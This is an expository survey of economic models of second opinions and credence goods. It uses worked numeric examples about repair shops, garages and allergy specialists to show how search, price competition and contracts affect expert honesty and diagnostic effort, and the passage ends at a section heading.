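Some firms sell only second opinions. The Devil's Advocate, a legal consultancy, gives second opinions on lawsuits but has no litigation practice. In *Temporal Differentiation and the Market for Second Opinions*, Sarvary argues that whether such firms exist depends on clients' existing plans, because a client has little reason to buy another opinion after one that confirms those plans.

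In Sarvary's model, a manufacturer must decide whether to make a product without knowing if there is demand for it. Suppose a batch costs 30 to make and sells for 100 if there is demand, and the chance of demand is 50%. Without advice, the manufacturer would go ahead and expect a profit of 20. One consultant forecasts demand correctly 75% of the time, at a cost of 1 per forecast. A better one is right 90% of the time, at a cost of 8. Their errors are independent.

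The cheaper forecast is worth 2.5 to the manufacturer if bought alone, and the better one 10, because either may prevent a wasted batch. If the manufacturer has already bought the cheaper forecast and it predicts demand, the better forecast is worth only 1.5, less than it costs to produce. If the cheaper forecast predicts no demand, the manufacturer would cancel the batch without another forecast, although there is still a 25% chance of demand. The better consultant would predict demand in 30% of such cases, and three-quarters of those predictions would be right. Producing the batch when the better consultant predicts demand earns an average of 45, so the better forecast is worth 0.3 × 45 = 13.5.

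The better consultant can therefore charge more for a second opinion than for a first. Half of all clients need a second opinion, so the better consultant makes an average profit of 2.75 per client, compared with 2 if it had no competitor. The cheaper consultant makes 1.5, as much as it would alone, and neither wants to trade places with the other. Sarvary calls this temporal differentiation. The less reliable consultant in effect screens clients for the better one by finding those who most need its advice.

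The clients gain nothing from the arrangement. Both consultants understand the client's decision well enough to charge the full value of each forecast, so the manufacturer's expected profit after fees is still 20. Hiding the first opinion from the better consultant would not help, because clients pay for a second opinion only if the first contradicted their plans. The better consultant can therefore infer the first opinion from the request.

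Temporal differentiation requires the better opinion to cost more to produce. If the better forecast cost nothing to produce, its seller would earn 10 from each client by going first and only 6.75 by going second, so the seller would compete for first opinions. Two firms with equal costs would not divide the market this way either.

Even with unequal costs, the firms specialize in first and second opinions only when those opinions are moderately reliable. When opinions are very accurate, or the experts draw on the same information, a second opinion adds little and both firms compete to give the first. Sarvary sees this among accountants, who bid close to cost for new audits. When opinions are unreliable and independent, both firms would rather go second. He suggests information-technology analysts as an example, because clients complained about their quality but paid high prices and often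 hired several. He describes his evidence as anecdotal, and because the theory has an outcome for each kind of market, it needs a stricter test than matching examples.

### Paying a diagnostician who sells no repairs

Sarvary assumes that consultants report what they find, which is more plausible for a firm that sells no remedies. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* calls separating diagnosis from treatment perhaps the simplest way to ensure honest service. Many countries apply this principle to medicines by having doctors prescribe them and pharmacies sell them. *Separation of prescription and treatment in health care markets* (Greiner, Zhang and Tang, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment that found a good deal of overtreatment when the same physician handled diagnosis, prescription and treatment. Overtreatment fell when a different physician had to provide the diagnosis and prescription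 for free.

Separating diagnosis from repair requires more visits than Wolinsky's split. Every laptop owner would need two visits, one for the diagnosis and one for the repair, at a cost of 20. Under specialization, only those with failed boards make two visits, and the average cost is 15.

Honesty also depends on the diagnostician taking no money from the firms that benefit from its advice. Sarvary mentions that the better consultant could pay the cheaper one for referrals. In the forecasting example, the better consultant earns 5.5 from each client whose plans the cheaper one contradicts. If it gave 2 of this to the cheaper consultant, the cheaper consultant would profit from predicting no demand, regardless of what it had found.

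A diagnostician with no motive to lie may still have no motive to inspect the laptop. If the fee is a fixed 10 per laptop, guessing earns the same amount. Paying only when the repair works would not help, because the diagnostician can safely answer "board" every time. The payment has to reward the diagnostician for finding that a cheaper repair is enough, and penalize them when that finding is wrong.

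With the numbers from the discounter example, the customer could pay the diagnostician 20 for a correct "connector" diagnosis and nothing for a "board" diagnosis. The diagnostician would pay the customer 20 for a wrong "connector" diagnosis. Careful work would then earn the diagnostician 10 on average, just enough to cover the effort, while guessing either diagnosis would earn nothing on average. The expert's markup and warranty created the same incentives, but here the customer owes the money wherever the repair takes place, so discounters no longer undermine them.

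The scheme works only if the two sides can agree on whether the repair succeeded, because a customer who falsely reports a failure collects 20 instead of paying 20. In *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*, Bester and Dahm consider the case where payment can depend only on the customer's own judgement of success. They find that a contract can always achieve the best possible outcome, including the right amount of diagnostic effort, if diagnosis and treatment can be separated. If one expert must do both, this outcome is harder to achieve the more the two sides discount future payoffs.

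## Models in which search can restore honesty or make it worse

In the fixed-price model of search, complete honesty is impossible because customers have no reason to check honest experts. Later models each change one assumption. In some, customers do have a reason to check, so experts can be completely honest. In others, cheaper search leads to more fraud, or experts cheat in a way that a second opinion does not catch.

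### Searching for a better match

Liu and Moriya extend Wolinsky's model to include customers' preferences among experts, such as a patient's concern for a doctor's manner or a homeowner's for whether a builder can come this week. Each customer has a match value with each expert, which the customer discovers on arrival and the expert cannot observe. Experts are still liable, customers still cannot see the work, and prices stay fixed. A customer can return to an expert visited earlier at no extra cost.

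Suppose every expert is honest. They then all give the same diagnosis at the same price, so a customer can gain only a better match from another visit. The best rule is to stop at any match above some threshold *t* and otherwise keep looking. At the threshold, the expected improvement from one more visit equals its cost. If *w* is the weight that customers put on the match, then

*d* = *w* × (chance that the next match exceeds *t*) × (average improvement when it does)

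Suppose match values are uniform between 0 and 1, with a weight of 0.5 and a search cost of 0.04. The threshold is then 0.6. The next match exceeds it 40% of the time, by 0.2 on average, so the expected gain from another search is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04, which equals the search cost. So 60% of first-time visitors draw a match below the threshold and keep looking, even though they believe the diagnosis.

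Those visitors expose lies by accident. The laptop prices from the fixed-price model can illustrate the effect on a shop's profit. A shop charges 80 to refit a connector, which costs it 20, and 140 for a new board. If the amounts in the match example are multiplied by 100, a visit costs 4 and the best possible match is worth 50 more than the worst. The price gap of 60 is larger than 50, so a customer who has heard both "board" and "connector" always takes the cheaper repair, however pleasant the other shop was.

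With many shops in the market, 40% of the people with loose connectors who visit any one shop are visiting their first, and the rest have already heard "connector" elsewhere. An honest shop sells to the 40% of all its visitors who like it enough to stop searching, and earns 0.4 × 60 = 24 per visitor. A shop that lies sells only to those who like it enough to stop and are also visiting their first shop. They make up 16% of its visitors, so it earns 0.16 × 120 = 19.2 per visitor, less than the honest shop.

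In general, if a share *q* of first-time visitors keep looking, shops stay honest as long as

(*P* − *c*) / (*p* − *c*) ≤ 1 / (1 − *q*)

The left side is the profit on a successful lie divided by the profit on an honest minor repair. In the laptop example, the left side is 2 and the right side is 2.5. If customers did not care about the match, *q* would be zero and every lie would be profitable, which is Wolinsky's result. As the search cost approaches zero, *q* approaches one, and honesty becomes sustainable at any fixed prices that include a markup on the minor repair and are far enough apart.

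Universal lying may be an equilibrium at the same prices if there are few shops. When all the others say "board", a shop that admits to a loose connector keeps every visitor and earns 60 per visitor. A shop that lies keeps only the visitors who like it and those who return after trying every shop because it was the best match. With three shops, it keeps 51% of its visitors and earns an average of 61 per visitor. With four, it keeps 46% and earns 55, so a shop would earn more by telling the truth. Even when search is almost free, universal lying is still an equilibrium if the profit from a lie is at least *n* times the honest profit, where *n* is the number of shops.

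### Why a better list of experts can increase lying

Platforms such as ZocDoc, for doctors, and HomeAdvisor, for builders, remove unsuitable experts before the customer starts looking. Suppose a platform removes the worse half of the matches in the example, leaving those from 0.5 to 1. Customers become choosier, raising their threshold from 0.6 to about 0.72. But 57% of the remaining shops exceed the new threshold, whereas 40% exceeded the old one, so the share of first-time visitors who keep looking falls from 60% to about 43%.

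Shops are therefore tempted to lie once a lie earns more than about 1.77 times the honest profit, down from 2.5 times. For laptop shops the ratio is 2, so they now earn more per visitor by lying (38.4) than by being honest (33.9). If they all lie, customers lose far more than they gain from the platform. Its better matches are worth about 6 to the average customer after search costs, but a customer with a loose connector overpays by 60, which averages 30 per customer when half of them have one.

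Liu and Moriya prove that screening has this effect when good matches are at least as common as poor ones. If most matches are poor, removing them may raise customers' standards enough to make them search more. The result also matters only when the profit from a lie is near the limit. If a lie earned 1.5 times the honest profit, shops would be honest with or without the platform.

Fixed prices matter more, because when experts choose their own prices after the diagnosis, customers who shop around push down the markup on the minor repair, which is what an honest shop stands to lose by lying. With many shops and the original matches, competition would cut both markups in the example to 20, giving prices of 40 and 120. An honest shop would then earn 8 per visitor with a loose connector. A shop that called the connector a failed board and asked for 100 would earn 25.6, because first-time visitors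 who expect to pay 120 elsewhere would think they had found a bargain.

Honesty can survive both price competition and nearly free search, but only if very good matches are rare, so that a shop the customer really likes faces little competition. Uniformly distributed match values do not meet this condition. The difference in cost between the two repairs must also be neither too small nor too large. Liu and Moriya conclude that policies to encourage search will do more for honesty when a regulator also controls prices.

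### When experts make honest mistakes

Customers also have a reason to seek second opinions on honest experts' diagnoses if those experts are sometimes wrong. Baumann and Rasch model this case and find that when experts sometimes fail to recognize minor problems, more fraud may offset an improvement in diagnosis, while customers seek second opinions as often as before.

The fixed-price laptop example, with a search cost of 6, helps explain how this could happen. A customer who hears "board" decides whether to accept based on how often shops call a loose connector a failed board, whether by mistake or on purpose. In the equilibrium with less lying, shops do this with 13% of loose connectors. If shops misread 5% of loose connectors as failed boards, and different shops make their mistakes independently, they can lie about roughly another 8% and customers will be exactly as willing to accept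 as before.

If a new testing device eliminates mistakes, shops lie more, and they tell customers with loose connectors that they need a new board just as often as before. These customers also still leave 53% of the time, because that rate keeps shops indifferent between lying and honesty. Only the shops gain, because fitting a new board after misreading a connector costs them 100, whereas a shop that lies refits the connector for 20 and charges the same price.

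More frequent mistakes can make shops fully honest. If shops misread 15% of loose connectors, a second opinion is worth 6.7 to a customer who hears "board", even if no shop ever lies, so every customer who hears "board" on a first visit leaves to get one. Of the customers to whom a shop could tell this lie, only 13% are on their second visit and will accept it, so lying earns 15.7 on average, while honesty earns 60. Mistakes have the same effect here as match values do in Liu and Moriya's model. This is an expensive way to get honesty, since customers pay for more visits and some still buy boards they do not need. With a search cost of 3, shops would have to misread only 6% of loose connectors to become fully honest.

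This depends on shops making mistakes independently. If every shop misdiagnosed the same laptops, a second visit would never correct the error, and customers would again have no reason to check honest shops.

Diagnostic mistakes also make a disagreement weaker evidence of lying. If diagnosis is perfect and one shop says "board" while another says "connector", one of them has lied. But if shops misread 5% of loose connectors and lie about another 8%, 5 in every 13 false "board" diagnoses are honest mistakes. In Fong and colleagues' model of reputation, an expert loses all future customers if a second expert contradicts the diagnosis. With these error rates, that penalty would fall on an honest shop almost four times in ten.

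The calculation assumes that a shop is always right when it diagnoses a loose connector. If shops can also mistake failed boards for loose connectors, the customer cannot tell which of two conflicting diagnoses is correct. Baumann and Rasch find that the effects of better diagnosis are harder to predict in this case.

### When customers must also search for prices

When customers can see which repair they get and garages post their prices, competition equalizes the markups and no garage lies, with or without second opinions. *Search and Competition in Expert Markets* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) keeps the visible repair but removes the posted prices, so customers must visit a garage to learn what it recommends and charges. A garage must fit a cooler to bill for one, so lying leads to overtreatment.

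Some owners can visit every garage for free, perhaps through a platform that collects quotes, and they take the cheapest offer. The others get their first visit free but pay for each additional visit. A garage can set a low price to win the owners who search for free or a high price to profit from the rest. If all garages charged the same amount above cost, any of them could win all the owners who search for free by charging slightly less, so in equilibrium garages choose their prices at random within a range.

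One of their numerical cases fits the leaking car from earlier, where a gasket costs the garage 100 and a cooler 400. There are two garages, 30% of owners search for free, and half the cars need a cooler. Owners will pay up to 200 to stop a leak from a worn gasket, and much more, say 2,000, if the cooler is broken and the engine is at risk. The garages' honesty then depends on the search cost of the other 70% of owners.

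If another visit costs less than 27.8, garages are always honest. Owners who pay to search will accept a markup of up to 3.6 times the search cost before they try the other garage, so at a search cost of 20 they accept up to 72 on either repair. Prices vary, but a gasket and a cooler bring the garage the same expected profit, so it has no reason to exaggerate. Cao and colleagues see this as an extension of the equal-markup principle to markets where prices are random.

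Above 27.8, search would allow a markup of more than 100, but no owner will pay more than 100 above cost for a gasket repair. The markup on coolers can keep rising, so garages begin to profit from recommending coolers to owners who need only a gasket.

If another visit costs 51.6 or more, there is a fully dishonest equilibrium in which garages always recommend a cooler. Suppose another visit costs 60, and consider 100 owners with worn gaskets. Each garage is the first stop for 35 of the owners who pay to search, and it can charge them a markup of up to 216 on a cooler, for a profit of up to 7,560. If one garage admitted that the owners needed only gaskets, it would sell to the same 35 and to all 30 free searchers, but at a markup of at most 100, for a profit of up to 6,500.

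There is also a partly honest equilibrium for search costs between 51.6 and 177.8, in which garages admit to some worn gaskets and lie about the rest. When a visit costs 120, they lie about 46% of worn gaskets. For an owner quoted the highest price for a cooler, a second visit offers a chance of a cheaper cooler, worth 39, and a chance of an honest garage, worth 81. These add up to the 120 the visit costs, so the owner is just willing to stay.

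If the search cost falls to 60, a second visit must be worth only 60 in equilibrium, which happens when garages lie 93% of the time. Honest garages are then so rare that the chance of meeting one is worth only 10. The chance of a better price is worth the other 50, more than before, because prices rise and vary more as lying becomes more common. The average bill for an owner with a worn gasket who must pay to search rises from 338 to 510. The lower search cost saves these owners nothing, because in equilibrium they accept the first offer.

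According to Cao and colleagues, the effect of cheaper search depends on which garages the extra competition hurts. When lying is fairly rare, cheaper search mainly increases competition among honest garages, so honesty becomes less profitable. It mainly hurts dishonest garages when lying is common. The threshold between rare and common depends on how much the unnecessary work costs the garage. If a cooler cost the garage only 10 more than a gasket, cheaper search would always reduce lying in this two-garage example.

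The rise from 46% to 93% is probably a poor forecast because it relies on unstable equilibria, as does the perverse result in the fixed-price model. If garages begin to lie slightly more than 46% of the time, owners expect less from a second visit and accept higher prices for coolers, which increases the profit from lying by more than the profit from honesty. Lying then spreads until every garage lies, which is also an equilibrium at this search cost. If owners adjust faster than garages, all the partly honest equilibria in which cheaper search increases lying are unstable in this way. In the stable partly honest equilibria, cheaper search reduces lying.

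The finding that very cheap search ends lying does not have this weakness, because when search costs less than 27.8, the only equilibrium in which all garages follow the same strategy is the honest one. Between 27.8 and 51.6, there is no equilibrium in which all garages follow the same strategy. Cao and colleagues note that there may be a small gap, but in this example it is almost as wide as the honest range. The model therefore gives no clear prediction for a market where search has become cheaper but its cost is still in the gap.

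The range of search costs that keeps garages honest also depends on how many owners search for free. If only 10% did, another visit would have to cost less than 9.7 to keep garages honest. If none did, every garage would charge the monopoly price, however little another visit cost. Owners must also be able to see which repair was done. If a garage could fit a gasket and bill for a cooler, no search cost above zero would make it fully honest.

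Adding garages can reduce lying or increase it. In the example with a search cost of 120, going from two garages to five reduces lying from 46% to 35%. But if a cooler costs only 10 more than a gasket and a visit costs 35, the same change raises lying from 12% to 72%. With more rivals, an honest garage is less likely to have the lowest price, so it has less to gain from competing for the free searchers.

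Owners can learn something from the price. When garages lie 46% of the time, any quote below 500 for a cooler is honest. A garage that lies is unlikely to win the free searchers, who will take a gasket from its rival if they can, so it charges the others at least 500. An owner learns nothing from a higher quote, and the chance that the cooler is broken stays at one in two.

### When cheaper firms sell only the minor repair

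Obradovits and Plaickner (2020), in *Searching for Treatment*, also assume that customers cannot see prices in advance, but they start with a single expert alongside competing firms that sell only minor repairs and cannot diagnose problems. If the expert admits that a problem is minor, the customer can take the diagnosis to one of these firms, so the expert's markup on the minor repair cannot exceed the cost of that trip.

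Low search costs make honesty less profitable for the expert. When search costs are high, the expert earns enough on minor repairs to be honest, and customers accept the advice at once, provided major problems are rare enough that customers visit the expert at all. At low and intermediate search costs, the expert recommends the major repair to some or all customers with minor problems. Some customers with major problems then wrongly reject the recommendation, buy a minor repair elsewhere that does nothing, and pay for a trip back to the expert.

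If the major repair is very expensive, total welfare can be highest when search costs are substantial. Adding experts often changes nothing, because customers who cannot see prices in advance and expect every expert to behave alike have no reason to visit a second one.

The discounters in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model create a similar problem by taking sales that would pay for experts' diagnoses. In the present model, diagnosis costs the expert nothing, so the low markup on minor repairs is enough to cause overtreatment.

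### When a failed repair brings the customer back

In the models of Liu and Moriya, Cao and colleagues, and Obradovits and Plaickner, experts are liable, so they cannot profit from a repair that fails. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. A customer has time for two visits. Some experts always recommend the right treatment, and the others, called opportunistic, do whatever pays best. Prices are fixed, and returning to the same expert costs less than finding a new one.

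Suppose a car sometimes fails to start. New wiring sells for 200 and earns the garage 80, and an engine repair sells for 500 and earns it 150. Finding a new garage costs 100, and going back to the old one costs nothing. If the engine is at fault, an opportunistic garage can replace the wiring first. When the car fails again, the owner knows that the engine needs repair and that any garage will now say so. The owner also knows that the first garage cheated, but returns because going elsewhere would cost more. The garage sells both repairs and earns 230, instead of 150 from the engine repair alone.

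If the wiring is at fault, the same garage recommends the engine repair, which earns more and always works. So opportunistic garages may recommend the wrong repair in every case. If they do, and half the garages are opportunistic and half the cars need only wiring, an owner learns nothing from a recommendation. Owners still accept it because going to another garage would cost more, 525 on average whichever repair the first one recommended. An owner who is told "wiring" expects to pay 450 in total by accepting, since there is an even chance of needing the engine repair as well, and an owner who is told "engine" pays 500.

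Cheaper search reduces fraud but does not eliminate it. If finding a new garage costs 50 instead of 100, owners who hear "engine" accept only 53% of the time, and opportunistic garages overstate half of the wiring faults instead of all of them. They still undertreat every car with a faulty engine, because a cheap recommendation gives the owner little reason to leave. As the search cost approaches zero, overstatement disappears in this example but undertreatment remains. Xu and colleagues find that opportunistic experts are never fully truthful in equilibrium, and that higher search costs make both kinds of fraud more likely.

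A larger share of honest experts can even leave customers worse off. Suppose nine cars in ten need the engine repair, and the share of honest garages rises from 10% to 20%. Owners then have more reason to believe a garage that says "wiring", so opportunistic garages can say it more often. The share of engine faults that garages pass off as wiring faults rises from about 4% to 8%.

A refund rule may not prevent undertreatment. In one variant of the model, the expert must deduct the price of a failed repair from the next bill. Some experts still recommend a minor repair for a major problem when most problems are minor, honest experts are common, and the major repair costs much more than the minor one. Customers are then suspicious of an expensive recommendation, so the expert secures the sale by recommending the minor repair and collects the rest of the major repair's price when they return.

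In the fixed-price model, a laptop owner should hide the first diagnosis, because a shop that knew of it would always lie. In Xu and colleagues' model, customers can instead be better off if experts know their history. An expert who knows that this is the customer's last visit cannot make a later sale, so it will not undertreat. Hiding the history protects customers from overstatement, but revealing it protects them from undertreatment, and which protection matters more depends on whether an expert has to fix the problem to keep the money.

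Xu and colleagues also consider diagnostic mistakes, which can excuse a failed repair and so make liability harder to enforce. When fewer than half of experts are honest, more mistakes lead to more fraud, because some false recommendations are right by accident and customers trust them more. When almost all experts are honest, mistakes make customers more cautious, and fraud falls.

The table compares the five models. The entries for Baumann and Rasch's assumption refer to the laptop calculation above.

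| Model | Assumption changed | Is full honesty possible? | Effect of cheaper search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Moriya | Customers also look for a good match | Yes, if enough customers keep looking to make a lie unprofitable | Supports honesty at fixed prices, but can undermine it when experts compete on price |
| Baumann and Rasch | Diagnoses can be wrong | Yes, if independent mistakes are common enough to keep customers checking | Less lying in the equilibrium where lying is rare, more where it is common |
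| Cao and colleagues | Customers learn prices only by visiting, and some search for free | Yes, if search is cheap enough and customers can see the repair | Can increase lying at first, but ends it below a threshold |
| Obradovits and Plaickner | One expert competes with firms that sell only minor repairs | Yes, if search is costly and major problems are rare enough | Can replace honest advice with overtreatment |
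| Xu and colleagues | Experts can charge for a repair that fails, and the customer can return | No, as long as some experts are opportunistic | Less fraud, but never none |

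## How agreement between opinions rewards diagnostic effort, and why price competition weakens it

Even experts with no reason to lie may guess, because customers cannot see how much effort goes into a diagnosis. In *Second Opinions and Price Competition*, Pesendorfer and Wolinsky (2003) find that when customers can collect several opinions and compare prices, price competition weakens experts' incentive to make this effort. Welfare is lower than it could be even with effort hidden, and limiting price competition raises it.

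Bester and Dahm exclude the motives for fraud from their model by assuming that all services cost the same, so experts gain nothing by recommending the wrong one. An expert who makes the effort to diagnose the problem always finds the right service. Nobody can observe whether the service worked, so a warranty would be useless.

Suppose a patient visits an allergy clinic with a rash that any of several hundred substances could be causing. A course of injections against the right substance is worth 300 to the patient, and a course against any other is worth nothing. The rash comes and goes even without treatment, so the patient cannot tell whether the injections worked. Each course costs the specialist 50 to provide, and each visit costs the patient 40 in time and trouble.

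Specialists can test carefully or name a substance at random. Testing takes effort worth between 0 and 50, depending on how busy the specialist is that day, with every amount equally likely. In Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's model, experts compete by offering contracts, but to keep the example simple, these specialists charge only for the injections.

### Agreement as evidence of effort

Two careful specialists will name the same substance. With several hundred substances to choose from, a guess will almost never match another opinion, so a patient who hears the same answer twice can trust it. To get two matching opinions, the patient has to find two careful specialists, which takes 2/*e* visits on average if a share *e* of specialists are careful. That is 2.5 visits when 80% are careful and 4 when half are.

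When two opinions disagree, each is less likely to be right. If 80% of specialists are careful, a first opinion has an 80% chance of being right. If the second opinion differs, at least one of the two was a guess, and each has a 44% chance of being right. A patient who doubted the first opinion enough to seek another therefore has even more reason to continue after a disagreement. The best plan is either to accept the first opinion or to keep seeking opinions until two match.

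The two plans are equally good when

(1 − *e*)*v* = (2/*e* − 1)*d*

where *v* is the value of the right treatment and *d* the cost of a visit. The left side is the expected loss from trusting a first opinion that may be a guess, and the right side is the cost of the additional visits. In the example, the two sides are equal when 80% of specialists are careful. Accepting the first opinion risks losing 300 with a probability of 20%, an expected loss of 60, and holding out takes 1.5 more visits, which also cost 60.

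The two plans are equally good again when only a third of specialists are careful, because a match then takes so long to find. But at that point a first opinion is worth only 100, and patients would stay at home at any of the prices considered below. When between one-third and 80% of specialists are careful, holding out for a match is the better plan.

### Why effort pays only if some patients check

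A patient who accepts the first opinion pays for the injections whether the specialist tested or guessed. But if the patient holds out for two opinions that agree, she sees exactly two careful specialists and buys from one of them, so a careful specialist has an even chance of a sale and a guesser has none.

Specialists cannot tell which patients are holding out. If a share *s* of their visitors are, and the markup on the injections is *m*, a specialist will test carefully when the cost of effort *k* satisfies

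*k* < *s* × *m*/2

Suppose the injections are priced at 150, a markup of 100. For 80% of specialists to be careful, testing must be worthwhile at any cost up to 40, so 80% of visits must come from patients who are holding out. Only 62% of patients need to hold out, because those who do make more visits than the others.

If no patient held out, effort would earn specialists nothing and they would all guess. But they cannot all be careful either, because then no patient would spend 40 to check them and a guess would earn the full markup of 100. The laptop shops could not all be honest at fixed prices for the same reason. *Personal research, second opinions, and the diagnostic effort of experts* (Agarwal, Liu and Prasad, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment on how often customers actually check and how experts respond.

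### How price cuts use up the reward for effort

Suppose one specialist cuts the price from 150 to 145, and patients can book injections by phone with any specialist they have seen. A patient with two matching opinions will choose the cheaper specialist, so the one who cut the price now wins all such sales instead of half. Carefully diagnosing a patient who is holding out now earns that specialist 95 instead of an average of 50.

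The price cut makes this specialist more careful, but it takes sales from others who had also done the tests. They respond by cutting their own prices. Once everyone charges the same again, each specialist wins half of the matched sales, as before, but at a lower markup.

Patients have good reason to buy from the cheaper specialist, because both specialists have already made their effort and paying more would not improve the diagnosis. But specialists made that effort in the hope of earning the markup, and each sale at a lower price makes the effort less worthwhile next time.

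The table shows outcomes when all specialists charge the same price. The last three columns are averages per patient, after subtracting the costs of visits, treatment and testing.

| Price of the injections | Careful specialists | Patients who hold out | Visits per patient | Patient's gain | Specialists' profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 31% | 1.5 | 0 | 126 | 126 |
| 150 | 80% | 62% | 1.9 | 50 | 69 | 119 |
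| 130 | 80% | 100% | 2.5 | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| 100 | 50% | 100% | 4.0 | 40 | 25 | 65 |

As the price falls from 200 to 130, specialists remain equally careful because more patients hold out, which makes up for the smaller markup. At 130, every patient is holding out, so any further cut reduces effort. At 100, only specialists whose tests cost less than 25 still do them, so half the opinions are guesses. Patients save 30 on the injections compared with a price of 130, but spend 60 more on visits. If the price fell below about 88, they would do better to stay at home.

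Competition pushes the price below 130, because at any common price a specialist gains by charging slightly less. This does not prove that the market must disappear, since specialists might settle on different prices, but in some versions of the model it can. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky (1998) considered several forms of contract in *Second Opinions and Price Competition Inefficiency in the Market for Expert Advice*, an earlier version of the article, and found that some produced no gains from trade.

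None of those contracts achieved the second-best outcome, which is the best one attainable when nobody can observe effort. If patients could observe effort in the allergy example, every specialist would test, each patient would make one visit, and the total gain would be 185. The gain is much lower at every price in the table because some patients must make extra visits to keep specialists careful. That part of the loss is unavoidable, but the fall from 110 to 65 could be avoided. It happens because a specialist who cuts the price ignores the effect on other specialists' effort.

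A minimum price of 130 would prevent that fall and leave both patients and specialists better off than at 100. A higher minimum would increase total welfare further, but patients would lose. The result in Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's 1998 version concerns total welfare, so it does not establish that customers benefit from price control. A maximum price of 100, unlike a minimum of 130, would do the same damage as competition.

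A fee for each visit could not replace the markup, because experts who guess would collect it too. In this market, only agreement with another opinion can reward effort.

### When agreement is weaker evidence

So far, we have assumed that careful specialists never make mistakes. Suppose instead that their tests name the wrong substance one time in ten, and that different specialists make different mistakes. At a price of 150, nearly all the patients who used to accept the first opinion would now hold out, and the share of careful specialists would rise from 80% to 89%. This extra care would offset the test errors, so a first opinion would still be right 80% of the time. Conversely, a perfect test would make specialists less careful. Baumann and Rasch similarly found that more lying may offset better diagnosis.

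At a price of 130, patients cannot respond in this way because they are all holding out already. Mistakes only make careful specialists lose some of their sales, so fewer specialists make the effort. The share of careful specialists falls from 80% to 72%, and a match takes 3.1 visits instead of 2.5.

Mistakes that careful specialists share are more dangerous to patients. If the standard test gives the same wrong answer every time for one patient in ten, two careful specialists will agree on that answer. Effort is still as profitable as with a perfect test, but one in ten matching diagnoses is wrong, and more opinions would only make the patient more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

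Careless specialists may also agree with each other, for example if they all blame house dust because it is the most common cause. If the real cause is something else and 80% of specialists are careful, about one in ten patients who wait for two matching opinions will hear "house dust" twice before they hear the right answer twice. Careless specialists then make some sales to these patients, so the reward for effort falls from half the markup to about a quarter of it. If only half of specialists are careful, a guess is as likely to be matched as a careful diagnosis, and effort earns nothing extra.

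Patients can partly protect themselves by considering which answer the specialists agree on. Two specialists who both name a rare substance have probably both done the tests. If both name house dust, a third opinion may be worthwhile.

Contracts that pay experts for agreeing can have the same weakness. Azrieli (2021) considers clients who cannot verify the truth, such as a journal editor who asks a referee to judge a paper. He studies hiring several experts to "monitor each other", which relies on the accurate information each expert gets through high effort. But if pay depends only on agreement, experts can also earn it by all giving the obvious answer.

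Agreement is no evidence of effort at all if the second specialist can see the first opinion and simply repeat it. The patient then has a match after two visits, whatever the first specialist said, so the first specialist has no reason to test either. Patients should therefore keep the first opinion to themselves, as the laptop owners should. (An expert who knows that someone else will check the case later may also make less effort, which is a separate problem.)

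A first opinion can influence the second even when nobody is trying to save effort. Advisory Board (2022) describes a study by Elmore and colleagues, published in *JAMA Dermatology*, in which knowing the first diagnosis swayed pathologists, sometimes away from the correct answer. Elmore recommends that doctors giving a second opinion not see the first if the aim is an independent diagnosis.

### Paying on the customer's own report

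A customer who can tell whether a repair worked can also reward effort with only one expert. In Bester and Dahm's model, the customer sees which repair the expert did and knows whether it worked, but cannot prove that it failed, so payment can depend only on what the customer reports. If the customer reports that the cheap repair failed, the expert must do the expensive one.

The laptop repairs show how such a contract can work. Refitting a connector costs the shop 20 and replacing the board costs 100. Half the laptops need the first repair and half need the second. Suppose the shop charges 70 to refit a connector and 100 to replace a board, and promises a free board replacement if the customer says that refitting the connector failed. Assume for now that delay costs nothing.

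The shop breaks even if it always replaces the board. It also breaks even if it always refits the connector first, because half of those repairs fail and the free boards cost it an average of 50 per laptop. But if it diagnoses each laptop correctly, it makes 50 on every loose connector and nothing on the boards, an average of 25 per laptop. So it will make the effort as long as a diagnosis costs less than 25.

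The customer has no reason to lie about the result. If the connector repair worked, reporting a failure would not reduce the bill, and a second repair would be worth nothing. If the repair failed, the customer can get the board only by reporting the failure. Bester and Dahm compare such contracts to an American proposal to pay hospitals a single price for a heart bypass and any readmission within 90 days.

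In the notation used earlier, with *h* for the probability of a major problem and *C* for the cost of the major repair, Bester and Dahm's condition for a contract to secure effort is

*k* ≤ *h*(1 − *h*)(2*a* − 1)δ*C*

Here *a* is the probability that a careful diagnosis is right, and δ is the share of its value that a benefit or cost keeps when a failed first repair delays it. If diagnosis is perfect and delay doesn't reduce value, both equal 1 and the limit is 25, as in the example. If careful diagnoses were right 90% of the time, the limit would fall to 20. The formula also implies that effort is easiest to secure when the two problems are equally likely, because a guess is then least reliable.

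When a failed repair delays the customer, a contract with one shop cannot both make the shop diagnose carefully enough and keep the customer honest about failures. Suppose a working laptop is worth 1,000 and δ is 0.9, so the customer loses 100 when a repair fails. Perfect diagnosis is now worth having if it costs at most 40, but a contract can secure it only if it costs at most 22.5. The shop would take enough care only if it bore the customer's loss of 100, which means the customer would have to pay less after reporting a failure. But then every customer would report one.

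Bester and Dahm solve this by having the customer hire one firm to diagnose and another to repair. The customer pays the same total whatever happens, but after a failure the diagnostician gets less of it and the repairer gets more. The following payments would work for the laptops.

| Diagnosis and result | Diagnostician receives | Repairer receives | Customer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Board" | 20 | 100 | 120 |
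| "Connector", and the repair works | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| "Connector", and the repair fails | −90 | 210 | 120 |

If a diagnosis costs 30, a careful diagnostician earns 30 on average after that cost, compared with 20 for always saying "board" and 5 for always saying "connector". The customer pays nothing extra for honest reporting, because the bill is 120 in every case. The arrangement is again vulnerable to side payments, which Bester and Dahm rule out. The repairer makes an extra 100 when a "connector" diagnosis is wrong and could share it with the diagnostician.

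They also report that Pesendorfer and Wolinsky considered separating diagnosis from treatment and still found an inefficient outcome. This is probably because customers in that model never learn whether the service worked, so they have nothing to report. The allergy patients never learn this either, so agreement between specialists remains their only sign of effort.

Bester and Dahm also assume that the customer stays after the diagnosis, and their single-expert contract depends on this. If customers could leave, discounters would undermine the contract as they undermine the expert's markup. An owner who hears "connector" could have the job done elsewhere for 20 and still save 40 after spending 10 on the extra visit.

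## When expecting a later check makes an earlier checker less careful

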